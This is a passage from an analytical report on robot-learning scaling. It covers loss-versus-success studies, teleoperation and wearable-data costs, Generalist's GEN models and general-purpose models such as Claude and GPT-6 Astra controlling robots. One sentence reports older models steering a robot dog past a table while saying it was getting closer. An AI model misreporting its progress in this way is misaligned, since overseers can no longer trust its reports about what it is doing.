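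*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) measured only prediction loss. Its models learned either to imitate people's actions or, as world models, to predict the next image. The main dataset was 8.6 years of people playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*, and a smaller one was 14 days of people steering a robot arm. On both datasets, the world models' loss followed power laws similar to those for language models.

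They also tested an extrapolation, which few studies do. After fitting the law for world models, they trained a model with 894 million parameters on about ten times as much compute, 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The best model size and amount of data agreed well with the prediction. The loss was slightly worse than predicted, perhaps because they had tuned the model little. This is good evidence for extrapolating prediction loss on game data over a tenfold increase in compute, but the calculation from 33% to 1% extrapolates success rates over a 60-billion-fold increase.

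The results also depend heavily on design choices. In imitation models that received each image as 540 separate pieces, the best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.32. When the model received each image as a single piece, the exponent was 0.66. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 9 times as large under the first design and 95 times as large under the second. A forecaster therefore cannot apply one robot model's exponent to another without checking such details.

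Pearce and colleagues argue that prediction loss can stand in for performance. They think earlier studies found a weak link between the two because those studies trained models on small datasets, repeating the data many times. A model that sees each example only once cannot memorise it, so its training loss is also a fair measure of its loss on new data. They reanalysed an earlier study of Atari games and NetHack and found correlations of −0.94 or stronger between loss and game score. For world models, loss had a correlation of about 0.8 with two measures of how much the generated video differed from the real one. This is strong evidence for games, but they did not test any robots.

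Robot datasets rarely meet their condition. Lin and colleagues trained their policies for 800 passes over the smallest dataset and 75 passes over the largest. The compute exponents from *TAIL* come entirely from varying the number of passes.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost robot arm picking up a green ball from between two red ones and dropping it in a basket. He then compared each policy's success on the real arm, over 930 attempts in total, with its error in predicting the movements in 25 demonstrations it had never seen.

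With more demonstrations, prediction error fell and success rates rose for every policy. ACT, a policy that predicts a long sequence of movements at once, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. But among policies of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, prediction error did not indicate which would succeed more often, so it added nothing to what the number of demonstrations already showed.

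Across different kinds of policy, lower prediction error went with lower success rates. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This reversal was partly because Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of movement, where errors are larger. But in most of the lowest-error policy's failures, the arm never left its starting position. People had paused before moving in the demonstrations, and the policy had apparently learned to pause as well. A test made of recorded demonstrations cannot detect this failure, because every demonstration eventually includes movement.

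A fairer comparison is between SmolVLA and π0.5, two pretrained policies scored over the same stretch. With 200 demonstrations, their prediction errors were almost equal. In attempts where the arm started to move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 73% of the time. Over all attempts, π0.5's success rate was still 73%, but SmolVLA's was only 38% because it often failed to start.

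The policies' own training loss was more misleading still. All except ACT learn by repairing deliberately corrupted demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do that. Cowling tracked two of these three kinds of policy during training. Their loss on unseen demonstrations rose two- to fivefold while the error in the movements they produced stayed level or fell, so anyone watching only the loss would have stopped training too early.

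Lin and colleagues also found that lower prediction error did not always mean better real performance. When they added new rooms and new objects together, the two had a correlation of −0.98. When they added only new objects, the correlation was −0.73, and at 16 objects the prediction error rose even though the robot did better. Adapting the image network with a small add-on gave a lower prediction error than retraining the whole network (0.0049 against 0.006), but the robot scored lower (0.72 against 0.90).

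| Study | What grew | What it measured | Did prediction error and success move together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | model, data, compute | prediction loss | yes in games; not tested on a robot |
| Lin and colleagues | rooms, objects, demonstrations | scores on a real robot, and prediction error | yes when rooms and objects grew together; less well otherwise |
| Cowling | demonstrations | success on a real robot, and prediction error | yes as data grew; no between runs on the same data; reversed between kinds of policy |

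Waymo's driving study also measured both prediction error and driving performance, and the two improved together over about two orders of magnitude of compute, though the driving tests ran in simulation. The robot company Generalist AI reports a power law for manipulation, but only in prediction error. These results suggest that prediction error is useful for tracking one design as it scales up with new data, but is a poor basis for comparing designs or estimating how often a robot will fail.

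### Experiments that vary one thing at a time

Lin and colleagues ran more than 15,000 real-world robot trials to find out which kind of data matters. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper instead of a robot, in up to 32 places and with up to 64 objects. Testers then ran the robot in places or with objects that were not in the demonstrations. They scored each step from 0 to 3 and ran the competing policies in random order to reduce bias.

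The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects. The exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, much larger than the meta-analysis average of 0.276 for data. Adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations in total, although more than 6,400 were available. This is direct evidence for the problem of correlated trajectories, since a demonstration's value depended on where it came from.

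Trained on 50 demonstrations for each of 32 pairs of place and object, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time on four tasks. In one task, the robot had to grasp the edge of a towel and fold it over, and it succeeded in 87.5% of attempts. If that means 35 of 40, as the test plan suggests, the 95% interval is 74% to 94%. Four people recorded the data for this task and another in one afternoon.

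From the fitted curve for placing a computer mouse on its pad, Lin and colleagues calculated that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. At the same pace, four people could record them in only about 19 afternoons, not counting the work of finding so many places. But the prediction extends a line through six points by a factor of 37 and assumes no error floor, and the researchers did not test it. A score of 0.99 also does not mean a 99% success rate. Towel folding had the highest score of the four tasks, 0.95, but only the third-highest success rate.

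Required precision can make the data curve much steeper. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots to insert pegs, stack blocks and roll balls, and measured task success. The failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations N. For a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations depended on the permitted error P as follows:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

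Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is the finest precision the whole system can reach. Suppose c is 1 millimetre, and tightening the tolerance from 5 to 3 millimetres takes ten times as many demonstrations. Going from 3 to 2 millimetres then takes another hundred times as many, and going from 2 to 1.5 takes ten thousand times as many. No number of demonstrations is enough to reach 1 millimetre. According to *Physical AI*, adding a camera at the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowers c.

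Pretraining reduces the data that each new task needs. *Physical AI* reports that in the Toyota Research Institute's comparison, which measured success in blind trials, a pretrained model needed only a third to a fifth of the task data to match models trained for a single task. Without further training on the task, its results were mixed. At the average data exponent of 0.276, three to five times as much data cuts failures by 26% to 36%. This is a worthwhile gain from pretraining, but far less than is needed to go from 33% failures to 1%.

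None of these manipulation experiments measured how success on a real robot changes as model size, data and compute grow together. *Physical AI* concludes that the evidence supports gains from diverse data and from pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but does not yet establish universal scaling exponents or the best model size for a given amount of compute.

### The optimistic reading

Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance is often moderate or poor today but improves faster with scale than language modelling does, so they expect significant gains from more data and compute. Their average compute exponent for robotics is 0.141, almost three times the 0.050 they cite for language models.

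The two exponents measure different things, though. The language exponent describes prediction loss, while the robot exponent describes failures above a fitted floor. Small reductions in prediction loss accompanied large gains in what language models could do, so a low exponent need not prevent rapid progress.

Robots may also gain abilities suddenly. In 18 of 275 data comparisons and 10 of 125 model-size comparisons, the smallest version never succeeded but larger ones did. A smooth curve fitted to small models would miss such jumps. But some of the jumps may appear only because the tests had few trials. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten trials in a row, and would then appear unable to do the task.

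A stronger reason for optimism is that the exponents assume that methods don't improve. If better methods made each FLOP three times as effective every year, as researchers have estimated for language models, the 16.5-year wait would shrink to 9.5 years. Nobody has measured this rate for robots, but individual improvements can be large. Cowling cut the idle seconds from the start of each demonstration and retrained the policy that had so often failed to move. In matched comparisons, its success rate rose from 5% to 49%. At an exponent of 0.141, the same gain without this change would have taken about 80 times as much compute.

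## Robot data as the limit on useful compute

More compute helps a robot only if it has recordings to learn from. Most of the text used to train language models already existed, but hardly anyone recorded people's hand movements at work until robot companies began paying for it. Epoch AI cited this data shortage as one reason for the compute overhang in robotics. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI announced that the shortage was over.

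### GEN-0 and its 270,000 hours

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a robot foundation model pretrained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The dataset was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week.

Generalist pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of this data and fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. It then measured how far the predicted next movement was from the recorded one. More pretraining data lowered this error on all 16 sets, following a power law:

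L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error after fine-tuning, D is the number of trajectories in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Generalist uses the formula to estimate how well the model would handle clothes after pretraining on a billion trajectories. The formula has no error floor, even though people button the same shirt in different ways, so no model can always predict the next movement.

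Model size mattered too. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. Generalist calls the small models' plateau ossification, a term from language-model research for parameters too settled to benefit from more data. It also calls the change between small and large models a "phase transition", but results at 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters cannot show whether the change is sudden. If the finding holds, a large dataset is wasted on a small model, and the robot needs enough on-board compute to run a large model.

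In blind evaluations on real robots, success rates rose with the amount of pretraining data even when Generalist fine-tuned its models on only 5.6 hours of task recordings. The best success rates, up to 99% in certain cases, came from models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much task data.

All these results come from Generalist, which offers its models to business partners. The fitted law describes prediction error, not task success. The company gives training compute only relative to its 7-billion-parameter model, so outsiders cannot place GEN-0 in Epoch AI's series. It also gives no costs.

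Generalist's own figures contradict its claim that data no longer limit robotics. Its training system can process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so one pass through the company's whole 270,000-hour dataset (about 31 years) takes four and a half days. In a week the system can process 420,000 hours, 42 times as much as the company collects in that time.

Hours are also a poor unit for measuring robot data. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. When it combined two kinds of data from one supplier, prediction error was about 3% higher than with either kind alone, although another measure of the model's predictions improved.

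### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

In April 2026, Generalist released GEN-1, a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of data. The company published success rates for three tasks, after adapting GEN-1 to each with about an hour of robot data.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

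The company's headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match those for these three tasks. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task it has tried.

The extra data can explain only a small part of the gain. The dataset grew 1.9-fold. At Sartor and Thompson's average data exponent of 0.276, that growth would cut the failure rate from 36% to about 30%. Generalist also used more compute, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, and it does not separate their effects. GEN-1 is therefore better evidence for improved methods than for a data scaling law.

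Generalist supports its reliability claim with long runs in which nobody intervened. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. If the company did not pick its best run, this shows with 95% confidence that GEN-1 fails at this task less than 1% of the time. It also folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.4%.

The next model needs much less data for each new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or a jar. With one recorded demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and no further training, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten parameter updates using five minutes of recordings per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of updates.

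GEN-1.5 had been in pretraining for more than eight months, and its prediction error was still falling. Humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that Generalist offered no independent validation. If the results are right, the data for teaching a robot a simple task now cost very little, and nearly all of the expense is in pretraining.

### Why recordings do not multiply like chips

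A developer with twice as many chips can do twice as much computation the same day, but an hour of demonstrations takes someone at least an hour to perform. It usually takes longer, because after each attempt somebody has to crumple the towel again or put the cup back. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that testing robots requires the same resetting, while language and image benchmarks do not. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that teaching one task by teleoperation takes hundreds of repetitions.

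Robots also have different bodies. Any language model can learn from the same text, but a recording from a two-fingered gripper contains no commands for a five-fingered hand, and a longer arm has to bend its joints differently to reach the same cup. If a company redesigns its robot's hand, some of its old data becomes less useful.

The faster compute grows, the faster data must grow to keep up. In Waymo's driving study, the optimal number of training examples rose as compute to the power 0.44. If the same exponent held for manipulation, compute growth of 4.5 times a year would require data to grow 1.9 times a year. Robot-specific compute is growing more slowly, at 2.3 times a year, which would require data to grow 1.4 times a year.

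Generalist added about 230,000 hours of data in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, or roughly 10,600 a week. That is close to the rate it announced in November 2025, although it said then that collection was accelerating. If it kept adding 10,000 hours a week to a dataset of half a million hours, the total would double in the first year, then grow 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. By the third year, the dataset's growth would fall behind even the slower compute trend. To keep up, a company has to expand its collection effort by a similar factor every year.

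### The price of ten times more teleoperation

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, puts the largest teleoperated dataset reported at that time at about one year of recordings. Rivière and Denain list Galaxea AI's R1 Lite, a robot that has made beds in a controlled setting, at $40,000. A cost estimate can start from these figures, assuming that an operator costs $30 an hour including overheads and that resets and breakdowns leave five hours of usable recordings per eight-hour shift.

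1. Going from one year of data to ten takes 9 × 8,766 = 78,900 more hours.
2. At five hours per shift, that is 15,800 shifts. Over 250 working days, it takes 63 operators with a robot each.
3. Wages come to 15,800 × 8 × $30 = $3.8 million.
4. The robots cost 63 × $40,000 = $2.5 million.

The total is $6.3 million over one year, or $80 per recorded hour. Running two shifts a day would halve the number of robots needed, and paying operators $10 an hour would reduce the total to $3.8 million. The estimate excludes buildings, repairs and the work of finding new places and objects, which Lin and colleagues found matter more than extra repetitions.

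A company could afford this, but the next tenfold increase would cost ten times as much. Expanding a dataset of GEN-1's size tenfold by teleoperation would take 4.5 million hours, or 3,600 operators working for a year, and cost $360 million. The robot-specific training of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 cost about $250,000 at 2023 prices. Ten times that compute would cost $2.5 million, and the price of computing keeps falling, while operators' wages probably will not fall.

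At the average data exponent of 0.276, ten times as much data cuts a 40% failure rate to 21%. On tasks outside the training data, where the exponent was 0.155, it cuts the rate only to 28%.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg's essay is best known for comparing the amount of robot data with the amount used to train vision-language models. By commonly used conversions, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that pace, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

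This is a provocation rather than a forecast, since nobody expects the rate of collection to stay fixed. Eight months after Goldberg's essay appeared, Generalist announced GEN-1, whose half a million hours of data equal 57 years. If those hours count, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. Closing the rest would take about 1,700 years at 10,000 hours a week, but 11 years if the dataset doubled every year.

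Robots may need less than 100,000 years of data. Most start from models that have already learned from text and images what a teapot is, and GEN-1 reached 99% on three simple tasks with less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total. But general-purpose work involves far more tasks, and in the Scientific American interview, Holson estimates that each step towards generalization takes about ten times as much data.

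Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with the optimists about how soon this will happen and what companies should do until then. He wants them to combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate an arm's path from geometry, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while doing it.

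Goldberg also organised a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at a major robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, one of those involved thought that the field would probably need both data and models, and that it was unsettled which would lead. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post on the debate, argues that access to data is changing the field whoever is right.

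### Recording people instead of robots

The cheapest alternative to teleoperation is to record people doing tasks without a robot. GEN-0's announcement mentioned thousands of "data collection devices and robots", but Generalist later said that the base models for both GEN-0 and GEN-1 used no robot data. The recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices while doing millions of activities. GEN-0's 270,000 hours are therefore not comparable, hour for hour, with a teleoperated dataset. GEN-1 adapts to a robot's body and learns the task at the same time, from about one hour of robot data.

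*EgoDex* (2025) combines video from a head-mounted camera with the three-dimensional position of every finger joint. The paper calls this kind of recording "passively scalable" because people can do it without setting out to collect data. Ordinary internet video lacks the joint positions. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubts that software will be able to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future.

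*EgoScale* (2026) provides good evidence that people's movements transfer to robots. It pretrained a policy on more than 20,000 hours of video from the wearer's point of view. The policy's error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in data. This trend showed no sign of levelling off, although it must eventually, since error cannot fall below zero. The error strongly predicted how well real robots performed, but the method still needed a small amount of matching human and robot data before the skills transferred.

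Recording people can also scale up much faster than teleoperation. Generalist's 10,000 hours a week would take only 250 people recording full time. About 440,000 people working full time could record Goldberg's 100,000 years (877 million hours) in a year. At $30 an hour, that would cost $26 billion, compared with $70 billion for teleoperation at $80 an hour. It could cost much less if people wore the devices while doing their regular paid jobs.

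Robot companies are moving toward training on video of people. In 2025 Figure announced that it would teach its humanoids from everyday human video, and Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked up objects.

### Generated video and simulation

Generated recordings are the only source of robot data that grows directly with compute, but there is still little evidence that they help with manipulation. Nvidia trained GR00T N1 partly on video from its Cosmos models, but in the V-JEPA 2 comparison, the robot controlled with Cosmos failed every pick-and-place trial. Video models also need real recordings, and few of those used for Cosmos 3 showed robots.

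Realistic images do not close the sim-to-real gap. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and a generated video can contain such errors and still look right.

GEN-1.5 suggests a more modest use for simulation. Generalist recorded a demonstration in a simulator and gave it to the model as an example. The real robot then carried out the task, although the model's pretraining had included no simulated data. The simulation only had to show what to do, because the model had learned the physical skill from real recordings. This approach reduces the need for real demonstrations of new tasks but does not replace the large dataset of real recordings.

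### Robots that record while they work

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data. They handled roughly 500 packages an hour, with a few drops and some human help. Customers paid for the sorting, and Ambi used the recordings to train its robots to stack packages, a related skill. But the sorting data contains little about kitchen tasks, and another four years of it would add even less.

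Factories already have many robots. The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Most industrial arms repeat the same weld or spray the same part all day, and their owners save little of the data.

Humanoids could supply more variety. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000 robots, doubling every six months. If all 16,000 worked 20 hours a day and recorded everything, they would produce 117 million hours of data a year, or 13,300 years' worth. Even without new robots, they would collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in seven and a half years.

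Most humanoids do little useful work, though. Companies buy them mainly for research and marketing. If one in a hundred did a real job for eight hours a day, the whole fleet would record about 470,000 hours a year, less than Generalist already gets from people with wearable devices.

Hardware is not the tightest limit on fleet data. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, 30 times the 2025 output. The robots built in one year at that rate, each working 20 hours a day, would record about 420,000 years of data annually.

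Denain and Rivière also consider a surge in demand for humanoids beginning at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. But they assume demand surges because robots can already do most manual work, so data from the resulting fleet could not have produced that ability. The data could improve robots that are already good enough to sell, but the hardest part is building a robot that good.

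### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the two-armed factory robot Baxter, thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues as follows:

1. Learning from large datasets succeeded with speech, images and text.
2. In each case, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what people need to understand it. They could do so because people had spent decades or longer developing ways to store and transmit speech, pictures and writing.
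3. Nobody has developed comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.
4. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the kind that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger.
5. More video of hands will therefore not produce dexterous robots.

He illustrates the fourth step with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

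Brooks expects that it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Like Goldberg, he has a commercial interest, since his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots.

The best reply to Brooks came from a test that his colleague Holson designed. In September 2025, Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, such as spreading peanut butter and using a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot foundation models, had completed 11 of the 15 with robots that have no force sensors. Holson had thought the key and the peanut butter would require force sensing. He now thinks a camera near the fingers can partly replace it, because the robot can see its rubber fingertips bend and the bread give way under the knife.

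This refutes the claim that such tasks are impossible without touch data, but missing touch may still make them slower. The woman with numb fingers did eventually light the match, but slowly, and robots without touch are often several times slower than people. Physical Intelligence's robots took about five times as long as a person to use a key. It is unclear how much of that delay comes from missing touch and how much from other causes, such as slow demonstrations.

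Recording people with handheld grippers also avoids part of the problem. A person can feel an object through the gripper, so the recorded movements include reactions to force, even if the forces themselves are not recorded. Teleoperators usually feel little or nothing, which Generalist blames for slow, hesitant demonstrations. But a robot may still need to feel when a screw starts to cross its thread, since that is hard to see. Brooks describes an experimental MIT device that also records touch, using sensors in the fingers of a robot hand. A person moves the hand, which is fixed about ten centimetres from their own, and feels the forces at its joints.

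### Manipulation in February 2026

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on 14 concrete tasks, 11 of which require a robot to handle objects.

| Status | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | picking and placing varied items in a warehouse |
| Validated in the laboratory | sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
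| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

Rivière and Denain rated all three navigation tasks as in pilot use or better. Among the manipulation tasks, only warehouse picking reached that level. Underwater inspection was in production, and robots were carrying people through buildings and delivering food in pilot projects. A ten-centimetre error can be harmless when a robot is crossing a room, but not when it is reaching for a glass.

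In warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items ranging from books to bags of sweets, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such deployments is above 99%. Companies can design the workplace around these robots, so the robots don't have to handle the unpredictable mix of objects found in a home.

Success rates for robots folding laundry depend heavily on the items chosen. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing quality checks. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, which is some of the best evidence of transfer in the review.

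For most of the other tasks, nobody had shown transfer. After training on 2,000 demonstrations, a Google DeepMind robot laced shoes successfully 70% of the time from an easy starting position. From messier positions it succeeded only 40% of the time, despite 3,000 demonstrations. A Figure humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but Figure did not show it working with other types or sizes of package. Figure's robots also loaded and started a dishwasher, but they did not handle cutlery.

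Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed would do almost seven hours of human work, close to a full shift, while one working at a tenth would do two hours.

Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average on Holson's challenges, which the company called its "Olympic" tasks. For most of them, it had collected less than nine hours of task-specific data. At the average exponent of 0.276, reaching 99% through more data alone would take about 1.2 million times as much, or some 11 million hours per task. Nobody will collect that much, so any progress to 99% has to come mainly from better pretraining and methods.

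### Later in 2026

GEN-1 shows that such progress is possible on some tasks, if Generalist's figures are right. Its tasks, which involve boxes, phones and car parts, are closer to the review's industrial tasks than to its household ones. GEN-1 also narrowed the speed gap by folding a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and for an earlier Physical Intelligence model. Generalist at first offered the model only to early-access partners. By the review's standards, these results are strong evidence of validation in the laboratory, but customers would have to confirm them in daily use for the model to count as deployed.

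In August, GEN-1.5 provided some evidence of transfer. After five minutes of demonstrations with a jar, it also opened cups and bottles it had never seen. Another version, which had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, swept with a banana when given one instead, and scooped the block up when given a dustpan. These examples show that the model sometimes improvises, but Generalist gives no success rates for them, so they don't show how often it would do so in an unfamiliar kitchen.

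Physical Intelligence also released a new model in April, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a steerable generalist with emergent capabilities. That month, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a much worse result from Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This figure and Generalist's 99% can both be accurate, because Generalist chose its tasks and adapted the model to each one.

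Holson has since published a harder set of challenges. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. He still expects a long delay between a good video and a product, since a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make one of these robots fail. He points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

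## General-purpose AI models controlling robots

Forecasts based on robot data or robot-specific compute assume that robots improve through models trained for robot control. In 2026, researchers also connected robots to general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If these models become good enough at controlling robots, robot capability will depend partly on general-purpose training runs, whose size can't be predicted from robotics trends.

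### Anthropic's experiments

At Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models from five developers. The simulated robots included the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12, and a seven-jointed Franka arm in a kitchen. They also tried a real Go2. The models could act in four ways:

| How the model acts | What it produces | Example of a result |
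|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | motor forces, or small movements of the robot's gripper | 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
| Written code | a Python program that controls the robot | the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Training a policy | the scoring rule, the network and the training schedule | the humanoid never stood up |
| Calling a pretrained policy | walking speed and direction, or corrections to an arm's movements | up to 54 points out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |

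The overall score, which excludes the navigation tasks, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. In simple tests such as balancing a pendulum, newer Claude models mostly did no better than older ones on the first attempt, but they improved much more after a failure. Gains were most consistent when the models could call a pretrained policy.

No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the ground. Berman and colleagues conclude that current models cannot control humanoids without a pretrained policy. The models were also 200 to 400 times too slow, producing one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds when balancing takes about 83 a second. Slowness does not explain these failures, however, because the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed.

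With the arm, which could wait between commands, the models often failed because they misjudged where things were. Berman and colleagues added a cursor that a model could place on the gripper's camera image to find out what object was there and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference in most tests.

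The researchers also paired the models with MolmoAct, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The general-purpose model could accept, change or replace each movement. On the 40 standard tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview replaced too many good movements and scored below two older Claude models. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. This suggests that a general-purpose model helps most with tasks outside the policy's training data, although each model had only 36 attempts.

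On the real Go2, no model completed a loop of the office corridors. Older models steered the robot past a table it was supposed to reach while reporting that it was getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a glass door that reflected the table, and someone had to stop it.

In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic staff with no robotics expertise tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. In the follow-up, *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy had Claude Opus 4.7 work alone. It finished four tasks, including connecting to the robot's sensors, in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the faster human team, but it still could not move the ball precisely enough to bring it back. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to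 general scaling, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train its models for robotics.

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* divides finding and following a person with a drone into five parts and compares models with programs written by people using coding agents. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat those programs on four parts, but its average performance did so on only three. It flew a real drone into a wall instead of through a doorway because its map of the office was wrong. The models' average performance trailed their best runs by about six months, so a forecaster who relies on best runs will expect dependable robots too early.

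### Results from later in 2026

Newer models controlled robot arms much better, mostly by choosing where the gripper should go and leaving the joint movements to conventional software. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), general-purpose models succeeded 20.0% of the time when they set the joints directly and substantially more often when they gave only spatial targets.

Software tools can make a large difference. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an hour per task to write and test control code, along with tools for finding objects and calculating joint movements. Its programs succeeded 95.2% of the time on LIBERO, the benchmark from which Anthropic took its kitchen tasks. Anthropic's best result with direct commands was 5.5%, but it used an older model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools.

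Some general-purpose models now outscore policies trained for robots. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 92.1% of 800 simulated attempts at tasks that require memory, compared with 60.8% for the best trained policy on the public leaderboard. General-purpose models may also cope better with change. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained policies typically keep 12–16% of their success rate on another benchmark when objects are in random positions, while GPT-6 Astra keeps 87%, which is strong evidence of transfer to new layouts. However, on five of that benchmark's harder tasks, Astra averaged 34%, compared with 58% for the best trained policy.

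These models are still very slow. On a real two-armed robot, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 88% when it chose each movement live and 41% when it wrote a program in advance. The live version corrected a mistake in at least 9 of 25 attempts, but a typical attempt took almost 13 minutes. In Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated locomotion took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulation was paused during these calls, which took nearly three hours in total.

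Humanoids still depended on pretrained controllers. In Galbot's tests, which used such controllers, GPT-6 Astra outperformed the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks. In *HITCH* (2026), a vision-language model directs where a G1 humanoid walks, looks and reaches, while separate software adjusts the robot's body 50 times a second.

### How forecasts could be too late

FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an August essay by Amelia Michael for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that forecasts based on robot scaling laws could miss a sudden advance. The full version on her blog, ameliakmichael, reasons as follows:

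1. Small vision-language models already do their part in robot policies well enough, so robot progress is only weakly tied to frontier progress.
2. A much stronger frontier model could control robots itself, either directly or by calling trained policies.
3. It could also improve training, through better simulations, existing video or new methods.
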